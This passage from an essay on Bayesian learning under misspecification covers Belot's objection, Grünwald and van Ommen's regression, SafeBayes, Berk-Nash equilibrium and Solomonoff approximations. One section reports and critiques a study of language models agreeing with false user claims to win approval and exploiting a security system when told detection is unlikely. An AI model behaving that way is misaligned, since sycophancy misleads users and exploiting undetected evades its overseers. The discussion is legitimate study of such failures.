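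For example, a learner might give probability ½ to a fair coin and divide the rest among sequences in which the ones eventually stop, with 0.45 for all zeros, 0.045 for a one followed by zeros, and so on. If the first bit is a one, the probability that the ones will stop falls to at most 1/6. If the next four bits are zeros, it rises to at least 74%. An adversary who chooses the bits can cause such reversals forever. The sequence then contains infinitely many ones, but the learner keeps returning to the view that they will probably stop.

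Belot proved that for any open-minded prior, the sequences that cause endless reversals are topologically typical. Non-Bayesian methods that never commit to an answer on finite evidence have the same problem. Belot objects that Bayesians must assign probability zero to their own failure, even when they know that failure is typical. Belot also rejects the claim that the troublesome sequences are mere sceptical fantasies, because observation eventually refutes every false sequence.

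Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues replied in 2018 that topological typicality is a poor guide to what a learner should expect. The sequences in which the frequency of ones converges form a meagre set, so a learner who expected typical sequences would have to be certain that long-run frequencies don't exist. This reply shows that typical sequences need not be likely, but it is less effective against Belot's more modest demand that a learner be allowed some doubt about its own success.

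*Bayesian humility* (Elga, 2015) allows for that doubt by rejecting *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs equals the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, a learner can believe that the ones will stop while giving every particular stopping time probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart extended Elga's reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. The reply shows that a coherent learner need not be certain of success, but *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the probabilities of such a modest learner can converge to certainty in something false.

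Suppose, for instance, that a learner gives probability ½ to a fair coin tossed forever. It gives the other ½ to a coin that produces ones 60% of the time until some unknown moment, after which there are only zeros. Each particular moment has probability zero, so this second hypothesis always predicts the next bit as if the coin were still in use. If the ones stop, the second hypothesis is true, but each new zero multiplies its odds by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The longer the run of zeros, the more certain the learner becomes that ones will keep appearing forever. The learner was humble, in that it gave this outcome probability ½ from the start, but this didn't help it learn.

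Two other replies change how the learner represents its beliefs. As Zaffora Blando reports, Simon Huttegger uses a framework that ignores distinctions between events that only infinitely many observations could reveal. This removes the failures Belot counted, but it also means ignoring whether the ones ever stop, which won't satisfy anyone who considers that question meaningful. Brian Weatherson replaces the single prior with a set of priors. Each prior assigns probability 1 to its own convergence but may assign less to the others', so the learner needn't be certain that they will all converge. However, the priors in a very wide set may never agree. If the set includes priors that give the truth arbitrarily small weight, some of them will still favour a false hypothesis after any finite number of observations.

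Zaffora Blando keeps the standard framework and asks which questions lead learners to fail. For several classes of question whose answers depend almost continuously on the data, success is topologically typical and has probability one under the learner's own prior. "Will a 1 ever appear?" is easy because the first 1 settles it, and a learner whose prior has full support can fail only on the sequence of all 0s. "Will the 1s ever stop?" is harder because no finite run of bits settles it either way. Every sufficiently complex class contains questions on which a Bayesian learner typically fails.

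## A regression whose posterior moves away from the best model

When the truth is outside the hypothesis class, the best a Bayesian learner can do is find the hypothesis in the class that is closest to the truth. Theorems show that it will do so under certain conditions. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a fairly ordinary regression problem in which the posterior instead moves towards worse and more complicated models as data accumulate, even though the best model starts with substantial prior weight.

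### What theory promises a misspecified learner

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values. If the model class has a single best approximation, the set contains only that value. The set can also contain several values, in which case the posterior need not converge.

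Suppose a learner starts with equal weight on two hypotheses, "20% heads" and "80% heads", and the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on "80% heads" by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds are around 10^60 to one in favour of one hypothesis, although both are equally wrong. Which hypothesis is favoured also keeps changing, as it did in Diaconis and Freedman's example. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, "80% heads" is the better approximation and the posterior settles on it, but slowly. After 50 flips, there is still a 10% chance that the learner considers "20% heads" at least as probable as "80% heads". If the coin really landed heads 80% of the time, that chance would be about two in a million.

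Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior also concentrates near the best approximation in much larger classes. The rate depends on the size of the class and on how much prior weight lies near the best approximation. The conditions on both are considerably stronger than those needed when the class contains the truth, and the regression example relies on this difference.

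### Perfect data points that do damage

In the simplest version of the experiment in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014), the learner predicts a number Y from an input between −1 and 1. A fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On heads, the input is random and Y is pure noise with mean zero and variance 1/20. On tails, the input and Y are both exactly zero.

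The learner averages over polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50. Each model assumes that the noise has the same variance at every input, which is false, so the class is misspecified. The class still contains the right curve, a flat line at zero, and its best approximation combines that line with a noise variance of 1/40 (the average of 0 and 1/20). This approximation belongs to the simplest model, which has about 56% of the prior weight, while the most complex model has about 0.07%.

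After 100 points, the learner's average prediction was a wiggly, inaccurate curve. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0,0), the same learner did very well. Those points had caused the bad predictions even though they lay exactly on the correct line. Grünwald and van Ommen call such points in-liers, in contrast to the outliers that statisticians usually worry about.

Their main experiment replaced the powers of one input with 50 independent variables, of which only the first four affect Y, each with a coefficient of 0.1. All the variables are zero at the easy points. Over 30 runs, the learner's expected squared error was around 0.075, about three times the best model's 0.025, until it had seen about 100 points. Always predicting zero would give an error of only 0.045. The learner also underestimated its errors.

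The learner eventually recovered with 50 variables, but took much longer with 100, even though the additional 50 were irrelevant. In a control experiment with constant noise, the same additional variables did practically no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, without proof, that a learner with infinitely many variables would never recover. A wider mixture therefore makes this problem worse. Replacing the prior with a uniform one over the models gave indistinguishable results, so a small prior weight on the best model isn't the cause.

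Other changes to the set-up mattered more. When the easy points were near (0,0) rather than exactly there, the same failures appeared on a smaller scale. A prior from the earlier literature worked quite well until Grünwald and van Ommen raised the share of easy points. Standard non-Bayesian model selection methods, including AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

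### Why log loss favours the wrong curves

A mixture of hypotheses can predict better than any single hypothesis in it. For a fair coin, the hypotheses "20% heads" and "80% heads" each have an average log loss of 0.92 nats per flip. An equal mixture of the two predicts 50% heads and has a loss of 0.69 nats.

Something similar happens in the regression. Complex polynomials can pass close to most of the data, so those with high posterior weight assume little noise. They all come near (0,0), where half the data are, and disagree elsewhere. Their mixture's predictions are therefore less spread out at the origin than at other inputs, which resembles the true pattern of noise better than any single constant-noise model does. But the curves all fit the same random noise, so their average isn't flat.

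For a single model with noise variance σ², the expected log loss is

½ ln(2πσ²) + (expected squared error)/(2σ²)

so at a given σ², the model with the lowest log loss also has the lowest squared error. This link doesn't hold for mixtures. Suppose the best model predicts zero everywhere with variance 1/40, and a mixture predicts zero at the origin with variance 1/400. At other inputs, the mixture has a variance of 1/40, but its average prediction is off by 0.2. At the origin, it gains ½ ln 10 ≈ 1.15 nats over the best model. Elsewhere it loses 0.2²/(2 × 1/40) = 0.8 nats. Half the points are of each kind, so it comes out ahead by about 0.18 nats per point. Its expected squared error is 0.045, against 0.025 for the best model.

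Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. The log(1/w) bound allows hypercompression because it limits how much worse a mixture can be than its members, but not how much better.

A learner could in principle notice this. If the data came from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the chance that the mixture would beat that hypothesis by K nats is at most e^(−K). In the experiment, the mixture beat the best model by more than 30 nats after about 90 data points. Under the learner's own prior, such a result had a probability of less than one in ten trillion, but Bayes' rule has no step for acting on this.

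The advantage ends when the posterior concentrates, because the mixture is then practically a single model again. In *Bayesian ridge regression*, the learner uses one model with all 50 coefficients and a prior that pulls them towards zero. Enough data determine every coefficient, so convergence theorems for finite-dimensional models apply and the learner is certain to recover. But it predicted badly up to a certain sample size, improved very slowly after that, and took much longer with 100 coefficients, so the theorems don't help if the data run out before it recovers.

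### An earlier proof for classification

The regression result is experimental, but Grünwald and Langford proved a related failure in 2004, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. Their learner must label examples 0 or 1 using an infinite list of classifiers, each of which outputs the value of one feature of the example. One good classifier is wrong 20% of the time. All the others are wrong 30% of the time, because they are always right on the 40% of examples that are easy and guess at random on the hard ones. The learner assumes that the best classifier's error rate is the same for every input.

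Suppose the learner has seen 1,000 examples, of which 600 were hard. A bad classifier gets all of them right with probability 2^(−600), so there is probably one with a perfect record among roughly the first 2^600 on the list. If the prior weight of the kth classifier falls off like 1/k, this one starts about 600 bits behind the good classifier. But the good classifier made about 200 errors, which lowered its log-likelihood by 722 bits, while the lucky one lost nothing. The lucky classifier's posterior weight is therefore about 120 bits higher. With more data it starts making mistakes, but by then another lucky classifier has overtaken it.

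Grünwald and Langford could bring the learner's error rate arbitrarily close to 36% by varying the share of hard examples, and it stays there however much data the learner sees. They also proved an upper bound on the learner's long-run average error rate. If the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 29%, and their construction reaches 14%.

The data contain enough information to find the good classifier. Grünwald and Langford prove that a different algorithm, which minimises an upper bound on the error rate using the same prior, always approaches the best classifier. The learner fails because it uses Bayes' rule with a false assumption about errors. Unlike the failures of priors that cover every possibility, where the truth or its close neighbours started with too little weight, this failure can occur however much weight the good classifier starts with, short of certainty.

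### Making the evidence count for less

If a hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio of any rival to it averages exactly 1, because multiplying each outcome's ratio by its true probability gives the rival's probability for that outcome, and those probabilities add up to 1. At a given sample size, the data therefore have at most a one in a thousand chance of favoring a rival over the truth by a factor of a thousand. This bound is not guaranteed when the hypothesis is only the best approximation to the truth.

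For example, suppose a model assumes that observations have a noise variance of 1, but the real variance is 4. The true mean is 0, and a rival hypothesis puts it at 1. The rival's log-likelihood ratio against the true mean averages −0.5 per observation, so it loses in the long run. But its likelihood ratio averages e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 per observation, because occasional samples favour it enormously. Any one rival is rarely favoured this strongly, but if the class contains enough rivals, some will be.

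The proposed remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*, before applying Bayes' rule:

generalised posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 the learner learns nothing. In the example, the average of the ratio raised to the power η is e^(2η² − η/2), which is at most 1 when η is ¼ or less. At η = ¼, four observations count as much as one did before, which compensates for a variance four times too large. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, explain that a small enough η in effect turns the misspecified problem into one where the best approximation is true.

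The same calculation applies to the regression. Away from the origin, the real noise variance is 1/20 and the best model's is 1/40, so models that differ from the best one only in their slopes lose their unfair advantage at η = ½. Grünwald and van Ommen observed a sharp change near that value in their main experiment.

The right η is unknown in real data analysis, so Grünwald had proposed an algorithm called *SafeBayes* to choose it. For each η on a grid from 1 down to 1/256, the algorithm goes through the data in order. At each step, it computes the generalised posterior from the earlier points, then calculates the average log loss on the next point for a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It adds up these losses and chooses the η with the lowest total.

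An ordinary Bayesian method would instead score the mixture. If the learner splits its belief about the fair coin equally between "20%" and "80%", the mixture's loss is 0.69 nats a flip, whereas the loss under SafeBayes is 0.92. Scoring single hypotheses removes the reward for hypercompression. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose η by the mixture's score, they got values close to 1 and no improvement.

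SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 in the polynomial example, and its predictions were good. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many data points as it did with constant noise, which is reasonable since half of them carried little information. Doubling the number of variables hardly affected it. When the noise was constant, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes at averaging over models, but it was better in ridge regression because the true coefficients were much smaller than would be expected under the prior.

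The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes finds the best approximation if the prior puts enough weight near it and the likelihood ratios between hypotheses are bounded. Normal distributions violate the second condition. The theorem also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, which a Bayesian would not normally use.

A power below 1 also slows recovery when the prior gives the true model too little weight. At η = 0.4, the learner that started at a million to one against the 60% coin would need about 1,725 flips to reach even odds, instead of 690.

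### Is there anything to repair?

Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes needs no repair if only log loss matters, as in data compression. Its cumulative log loss in the experiment was excellent. But it did badly on squared error and on estimating its own accuracy, and a learner needs a smaller η only if these matter. This is still a limitation of Bayes' rule, since part of its appeal is that one posterior is supposed to serve every purpose.

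Another response is to fix the model. Anyone who plotted these data would see many points at the origin and let the noise vary with the input. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to produce the problem, and they leave open whether real data behave this way. The problem could still occur in models with many variables, where it would be harder to see.

*Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (Labarthe, 2026) offers some evidence from real networks. The models place a network's members in a space and assume that links become less likely with distance. A variant of SafeBayes selected η below 1 for all six real networks tested, and for a network of dolphins it selected 0.3 regardless of the order of the data. Labarthe's conclusion that such models are misspecified in practice is plausible.

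It is less clear that the networks show hypercompression. Labarthe's variant scores the mixture's log loss, the criterion that gave values near 1 in the regression. A low η by that measure means the standard mixture predicts new links badly, whereas under hypercompression it predicts too well. An unsuitable prior could also lower η, as it did in the ridge regression. The synthetic networks can't settle this, because Labarthe generated them all with a rule that violates the model.

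### Choosing the power

*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) points out that methods for choosing η have different aims, and they often give different values. Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods by checking how often each one's 95% credible region contained the best parameter value, which should happen 95% of the time. All four did well when the misspecification was mild. When the noise depended strongly on the inputs, only one reached 95%, and Martin had co-developed it for this purpose. In a logistic regression with a badly wrong curve, all four failed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SafeBayes, which is designed to predict well. In Wu and Martin's linear regressions, η hardly affected the estimates themselves, whereas in Grünwald and van Ommen's it determined which models the learner believed.

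Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, found that methods for choosing the power can disagree even with unlimited data. In their simulations of a regression that omitted a relevant variable, the power chosen by SafeBayes approached a constant as the sample size n grew. Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the mixture's log loss on left-out points, chose powers that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. At that rate, the n observations together never count for more than a fixed number of observations, so the posterior does not narrow as n grows.

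The cause is probably the same preference for useful mixtures. The model assumed a noise variance of 1, but the omitted variable raised the real variance to 2. A mixture can supply the missing variance only if the learner stays uncertain about its coefficients. Ray and colleagues prove that the posterior still narrows around the best-fitting parameters if the power shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The power must shrink more slowly than 1/√n for the posterior mean to match the standard estimate closely.

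Some methods for choosing η cannot do so even in simple cases. One uses a posterior predictive check to pick the η whose predictions look most like the observed data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard normal regression with known variance, this check gives the same result for every η. If the variance is unknown, the check's result under a common default prior doesn't depend on the data, so the choice of η is fixed in advance. New methods are still appearing, such as the one in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), but none has become standard.

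As Jewson notes, a single η can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter, even if it is chosen perfectly. In the regression with points at (0,0), for example, the uncertainty the best model implies about the height of the line at zero is correct with plenty of data, so that parameter needs η = 1. The real variance of the estimated slopes is twice what the model implies, because all the information about them comes from the noisy points, so they need η = ½. The variance of the estimated noise variance is 2.5 times what the model implies, so that parameter needs η = 0.4. Any single η makes the learner overconfident about some of these parameters or too cautious about others. Jewson describes methods that instead adjust the shape of the likelihood, so that the uncertainty about each parameter is right in large samples.

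### Changing more than the power

Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that for some problems no choice of η works. A learner can then replace the log-likelihood with the loss it aims to minimize. In Wu and Martin's logistic example, the aim is to find the improvement in a medical measurement above which patients report feeling better. Using the number of misclassified patients as the loss, together with Martin's method for setting η, gave the 95% coverage that every method had missed.

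The ordinary posterior is the distribution over hypotheses that minimises the expected loss on the data plus a penalty, the KL divergence from the prior. That penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives any probability to hypotheses the prior ruled out. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*, replace it with one that has a fixed upper limit. The loss keeps growing as data accumulate, so it eventually outweighs any prior, even one that breaks Cromwell's rule. They prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, the learner converges on the hypotheses with the lowest loss at a rate just slower than 1/n. However, much of the prior's purpose is to protect against overfitting, and a prior that the data can always outweigh gives a very flexible model little protection.

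*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) fixes the learning rate at 1 instead of tuning it, in a method built around prediction, and reports that other values make little difference. It uses the method to check whether a standard Bayesian analysis is adequate, which may be the more useful first step when someone can still improve the model.

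Most of these repairs help a learner find its best approximation, which in the regression was the true curve. Economists, however, often want to know a quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, that differs from the value that best fits a wrong model. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) study such cases in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*. They find that, even with unlimited data, a Bayesian should concentrate on the best-fitting value only under priors that treat the misspecification as negligible, and that seemingly small changes to those priors undo the result. They suggest reporting an interval around that value that widens as the fit gets worse. Their analysis takes the distribution of the data as given, but if an agent's own actions affect what it observes, the best approximation can shift as the agent learns.

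## A seller who generates the evidence for a wrong demand curve

Unlike the learner in the regression, a seller affects its own data through the price it charges. Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a seller with a wrong model of demand may therefore keep changing its price forever. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) developed a general theory of how such agents behave in the long run.

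### Two prices that each make the other look better

In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the seller can charge 2 or 10. Sales at each price have a variance of 1 and average 42 − 4 × price, which is 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. There are no costs, so average profit is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The seller correctly assumes that demand follows a straight line, but it considers only intercepts from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5. The model is misspecified because these ranges exclude the true intercept of 42 and the true slope of 4.

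Suppose the seller always charges 2. Of its lines, only the one with intercept 40 and slope 3 predicts sales of 34 at that price. This line fits everything the seller observes, but it predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the seller raises its price to 10. If it charges 10 for long enough, it comes to favour lines that predict sales of 2 at that price. All of those lines predict a revenue of more than 53 at the low price, so the seller goes back to charging 2.

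No line in the class fits the sales at both prices. If the seller charges 2 in more than 15 of every 16 periods, its best approximation has an intercept of 40 and a slope that depends on the mix of prices. When the slope is 10/3, the seller expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high one. It is then indifferent between the prices because it expects to earn 66.7 at either.

At the low price of 2, actual sales are 2/3 of a unit above this forecast, which lowers the estimated slope. At the high price of 10, they are 14/3 below it, which raises the slope. The effect on the slope is proportional to the price times the error. That product is 4/3 at the low price and 140/3 at the high one, so one period at 10 cancels out 35 periods at 2, and in equilibrium the seller charges 2 in 35 of every 36 periods. The price never settles, but *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with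 Misspecified Models* (2019) proves, under a condition that holds here, that if the share of periods at each price converges, it converges to an equilibrium share.

The seller's average revenue is (35 × 68 + 20)/36 = 66.7, exactly what it expects. It could compare its total revenue with its forecasts forever and find nothing wrong, although it earns 2% less than it could. The error is obvious only in the sales at the high price, which average 2 when the seller expects 6.7, a gap of more than four standard deviations. Bayes' rule does not detect this gap because it only compares the lines in the class with each other.

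### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo call this outcome a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, after Berk's theorem about misspecified learners and the Nash equilibrium of game theory. It consists of a way of behaving and a belief that meet two conditions:

- Every action the agent takes is optimal given the belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the agent's actions according to how often it takes them.

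They proved that, under mild conditions on the model, at least one such equilibrium exists when the agent has finitely many actions. If small random shocks also affect the payoffs and the agent's behaviour converges, it must converge to one of these equilibria.

A belief is *self-confirming* if it correctly predicts the results of the actions the agent takes, even if it is wrong about other actions. The dogmatic AIXI eventually has such a belief. The seller's equilibrium belief is not self-confirming, because it gives wrong forecasts for both prices the seller charges.

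A wrong model can still lead to the right action. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker faces a progressive tax but believes the tax rate on each extra unit of income is constant. If the worker fits a straight line with a free intercept to past tax bills, the slope equals the true average rate on extra income at the current level of effort, and the worker chooses the right effort. A worker who instead assumes tax is a fixed share of income learns the average rate on all income, which is lower, and works too much.

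*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) introduced a broader concept to cover behaviour that never settles. A set of actions is self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the results of actions in the set. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to the largest such set, which contains every action that a learner takes infinitely often. For Nyarko's seller, both prices are rationalizable, although neither is an equilibrium by itself.

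### An overconfident agent who learns to do worse

The seller's observations keep giving it reason to abandon its current choice, but observations can also reinforce a mistake. In 2018, Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack studied an agent that is certain its ability is greater than it is. When results disappoint, the agent blames something else, such as a teammate, and adjusts its effort accordingly.

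For example, suppose that a team's output, after subtracting the cost of effort, is

ability + teammate's quality × effort − effort²/2

The best effort equals the teammate's quality. If the agent's ability is 50 and the teammate's quality is 10, the best effort is 10 and output is 100. But the agent is certain that its ability is 74. At an effort of 10, it therefore concludes that the teammate's quality is only 7.6, which would explain why output is 24 units lower than an ability of 74 should produce with a teammate of quality 10. It reduces its effort to 7.6, and output falls to 97.1. The teammate's quality affects output less when the agent works less, so explaining the same 24 units now takes a lower estimate of quality. The agent lowers its estimate to 6.8 and reduces its effort again.

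If the agent keeps re-estimating from its latest results, each round makes its decisions worse, and its effort approaches 6 while output approaches 92. At those values its forecasts are exactly right, and the belief is self-confirming.

An underconfident agent who puts its ability at 26 makes an error of the same size but loses less. It overestimates the teammate and works harder, but the extra effort then lowers its estimate of the teammate's quality. Its effort goes from 10 to 12.4, then to 11.9, and settles at 12, where output is 98. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) identifies this asymmetry in a variant of the problem and suggests that it may help explain why overconfidence is more common than underconfidence.

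### Which equilibria attract beliefs

An agent may never settle into an equilibrium, even when there is only one. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) gives the example of a seller whose customers value its product at between 3 and 7, with all values equally likely. The seller can charge any whole number from 3 to 7, and it considers only two possible ranges for the customers' values, 0 to 8 and 2 to 10.

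At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The lower range predicts 3/8 and the higher range 5/8, so the two fit equally badly. A price of 5 is optimal under the higher range, which makes it a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the only one. But the odds between the two ranges keep wandering, as they did between "20% heads" and "80% heads" for the fair coin, and eventually they favour the lower range. The seller then cuts its price to 4. At that price three quarters of customers buy, exactly as the higher range predicts, so the seller returns to 5. The seller never settles on one price, although a constant price of 4 would earn 3 per customer, against 2.5 at a price of 5.

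Fudenberg and colleagues proved that an agent can settle on an action only if the action is optimal whichever of the best-fitting hypotheses the agent comes to believe. The result requires that the prior doesn't give vanishingly small weight to hypotheses near the best-fitting ones. If the action is the only optimal one under every belief over the best-fitting hypotheses, an agent whose initial belief is close enough to one of those beliefs will probably take that action forever. Starting closer can make the probability as close to one as desired. These results hold however patient the agent is.

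Sometimes beliefs can settle at any of several equilibria, depending on chance. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm chooses low or high output, and a competitor responds after seeing the choice. The competitor produces a lot two thirds of the time if the firm's output is low, but only one third of the time if it is high. The firm wrongly believes that the competitor chooses without seeing its output. High output earns 2.33 on average and low output 1.83. But a firm that has stuck with low output has seen the competitor produce a lot two thirds of the time. It expects the same if it switches, so it calculates that high output would earn only 1.67. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that both choices have a positive probability of becoming permanent, whatever weights the firm initially gives the hypotheses in its class.

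The result for this example depends on the firm's belief that its output doesn't affect the competitor. In other settings, the prior can rule out an attracting equilibrium completely. For instance, a central bank that is nearly certain that fixing its exchange rate would provoke speculative attacks never fixes it, so it never learns that attacks would be rare.

### Comparing the model with a rival

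Unlike the agents so far, the one Ba studied compares its model with a rival. It acts on one model at a time while keeping track of the other. After each observation it calculates the *Bayes factor*, the probability that the rival gave to all the observations so far divided by the probability that the current model gave to them. If this ratio exceeds a fixed threshold greater than 1, the agent switches to the rival, and it can later switch back by the same rule.

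Nyarko's seller would soon abandon its model if the rival were the true demand curve. When the seller's estimated slope is 10/3, one period at the high price favours the true curve by 10.9 nats on average, a factor of more than 50,000. But the overconfident agent may keep its model. At an effort of 6, its model predicts output as well as the true model does, so further observations don't favour either one.

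Ba proved that a model can survive against every rival if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which an agent using only that model might settle. A wrong model can therefore survive even against the true one. For example, an investor who is extremely pessimistic about the stock market stays out of it and sees nothing that contradicts the pessimism, while an extremely optimistic investor trades and gradually learns the truth.

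The model's prior must also be concentrated near the equilibrium belief. Suppose the model gives its best-fitting hypothesis a prior weight of 1%, and a rival model contains only that hypothesis. The rival's likelihood eventually reaches about 100 times the first model's, so the agent switches at any threshold below 100. A correct model that spreads its prior over many hypotheses has the same disadvantage. Ba therefore concludes, in a later version of *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, that simple wrong models with entrenched priors can be more robust than complex correct ones.

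How the agent scores models also matters. *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (Ba, 2025) considers an agent that judges each model by whichever of its hypotheses fits best in hindsight. If outcomes are continuous, no model survives every rival, however high the threshold. Even the true model fails, because a rival with enough hypotheses can fit the noise better.

In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study models that spread according to payoffs instead of fit. A few agents in a population adopt a broader model, which spreads if they earn more than the others. A model that fits better can still fail to spread, because correcting one false assumption while keeping another may lead to a worse action. Self-confirming equilibria always survive here too, since a broader model can't explain the observed results any better. A model that is wrong only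 about untried actions can therefore last under either this rule or Ba's, although Ba's also requires a suitable prior.

### A test on language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, applied this theory to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In their account, the model either agrees with a false statement or corrects it. Agreement wins approval with probability p_S and correction with probability p_H. The model wrongly assumes that these two probabilities add up to one, so it tries to learn a single number θ, the chance that agreement wins approval. If it agrees in a share π of cases, its best approximation is

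θ = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

It prefers to agree when θ is above ½ and to correct when θ is below ½.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and correction 90% of the time. A model that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6 and infers that users would approve of correction only 40% of the time. It therefore keeps agreeing, and its belief is self-confirming. If the rates are instead 20% and 40%, a model that always agrees estimates θ at 0.2 and switches to correcting. Once it has corrected users for long enough, it estimates θ at 0.6 and switches back. It keeps changing its behaviour, as Nyarko's seller does. Without the false assumption that the two rates sum to 100%, it would learn to correct users in both cases.

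Xu and colleagues tested six models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree with it or correct it. Its instructions were to maximise a satisfaction score, which was 0 or 1 in each round. The models' parameters stayed fixed, and the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. They did ten runs of 50 rounds for each of 100 combinations of approval rates.

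| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Always corrects | Almost no agreement |
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Always agrees | Almost total agreement |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either behaviour can last | Agreement varied widely |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Alternates | Most frequent switching |

The results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that the models make the false assumption. Xu and colleagues recorded only the models' choices and presumed that training had given them this assumption. A simple rule with no world model, which repeats the last action if it won approval and otherwise switches, produces a similar pattern. This rule switches in 80% of rounds when both approval rates are 20%, but in only 20% of rounds when both are 80%. Because it switches so rarely in the second case, one run may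 mostly agree over its last ten rounds while another mostly corrects. If agreement wins approval 10% of the time and correction 90%, the rule agrees in only 10% of rounds.

The wide variation when both rates are high is also ambiguous. Xu and colleagues' summary for the six models combines cases where agreeing is the better choice with cases where correcting is. An agent that knew the true rates would always agree in the first kind of case and always correct in the second, so its behaviour would vary widely too.

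A better test would be to take a model that has won approval by always agreeing and ask it how often a correction would succeed. If it holds the false assumption, it should give a low estimate. A model that had explored too little, like the gambler who quit early, might give a much higher estimate or answer "I don't know."

The second experiment concerned deception. In each round, the model could act honestly for 10 points or try to exploit a security system. An exploit earned 100 points if undetected and lost 100 if detected, so it scored more than honesty on average only if the risk of detection was below 45%. Xu and colleagues varied that risk from 0% to 100% and used three prompts to give the models different beliefs about it.

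One prompt told the model that it estimated the risk at less than 10% and rarely updated this belief, even after failures. With this prompt, models chose the exploit nearly every time, even when the system always caught them. The theory predicts this, because an agent that can't believe in a risk above 10% expects at least 80 points from each exploit. But the prompt supplied the false belief and told the model to keep it, so the experiment shows that models will act on a stated belief despite up to ten contrary results in the same prompt, but not that they develop such beliefs themselves.

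Another prompt told the model to estimate the risk from how often the system had caught it, but to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. Models exploited less as the true risk rose, but many didn't stop completely even when the risk was above 45%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the range of beliefs the prompt allowed. The short memory could also explain it, because after ten honest rounds the prompt no longer contains any record of a failed exploit.

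The last prompt put the risk above 90%, and models given it almost never chose the exploit, even when detection was impossible. Xu and colleagues tested only prompts, but they propose building AI systems that can't form beliefs optimistic enough to justify unsafe actions, for example by selecting pre-training data or removing particular circuits from the network. Such a system would in effect have a dogmatic prior that its designers had chosen for safety. If they ruled out the wrong action, the system couldn't learn of the mistake from experience.

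## A neural network trained on the outputs of random programs

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, but one can sample from an approximation to its prior by running random programs under a time limit. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks on millions of such samples. This is probably the widest mixture anyone has tried to train a network on. The networks learned to predict these sequences fairly well. But Li and Teng (2026) proved in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a network can match a mixture almost perfectly on average and still do very badly on a source with a small prior weight.

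### Why training leads towards the mixture

Suppose a network trains on a million unlabeled sequences of coin flips, half from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. About 700,000 sequences begin with a head (450,000 from the biased coin and 250,000 from the fair one), and about 530,000 of those continue with another. After one head, the forecast for a second head that gives the lowest log loss is 530/700, or 75.7%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After one head, the biased coin has a posterior probability of 450/700, or 64.3%, and 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757.

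This works for any collection of sources. If each source supplies a share w of the training sequences, the sequences as a whole follow the mixture ξ in which that source has prior weight w. For any predictor ρ,

expected log loss of ρ = entropy of ξ + KL divergence of ρ from ξ

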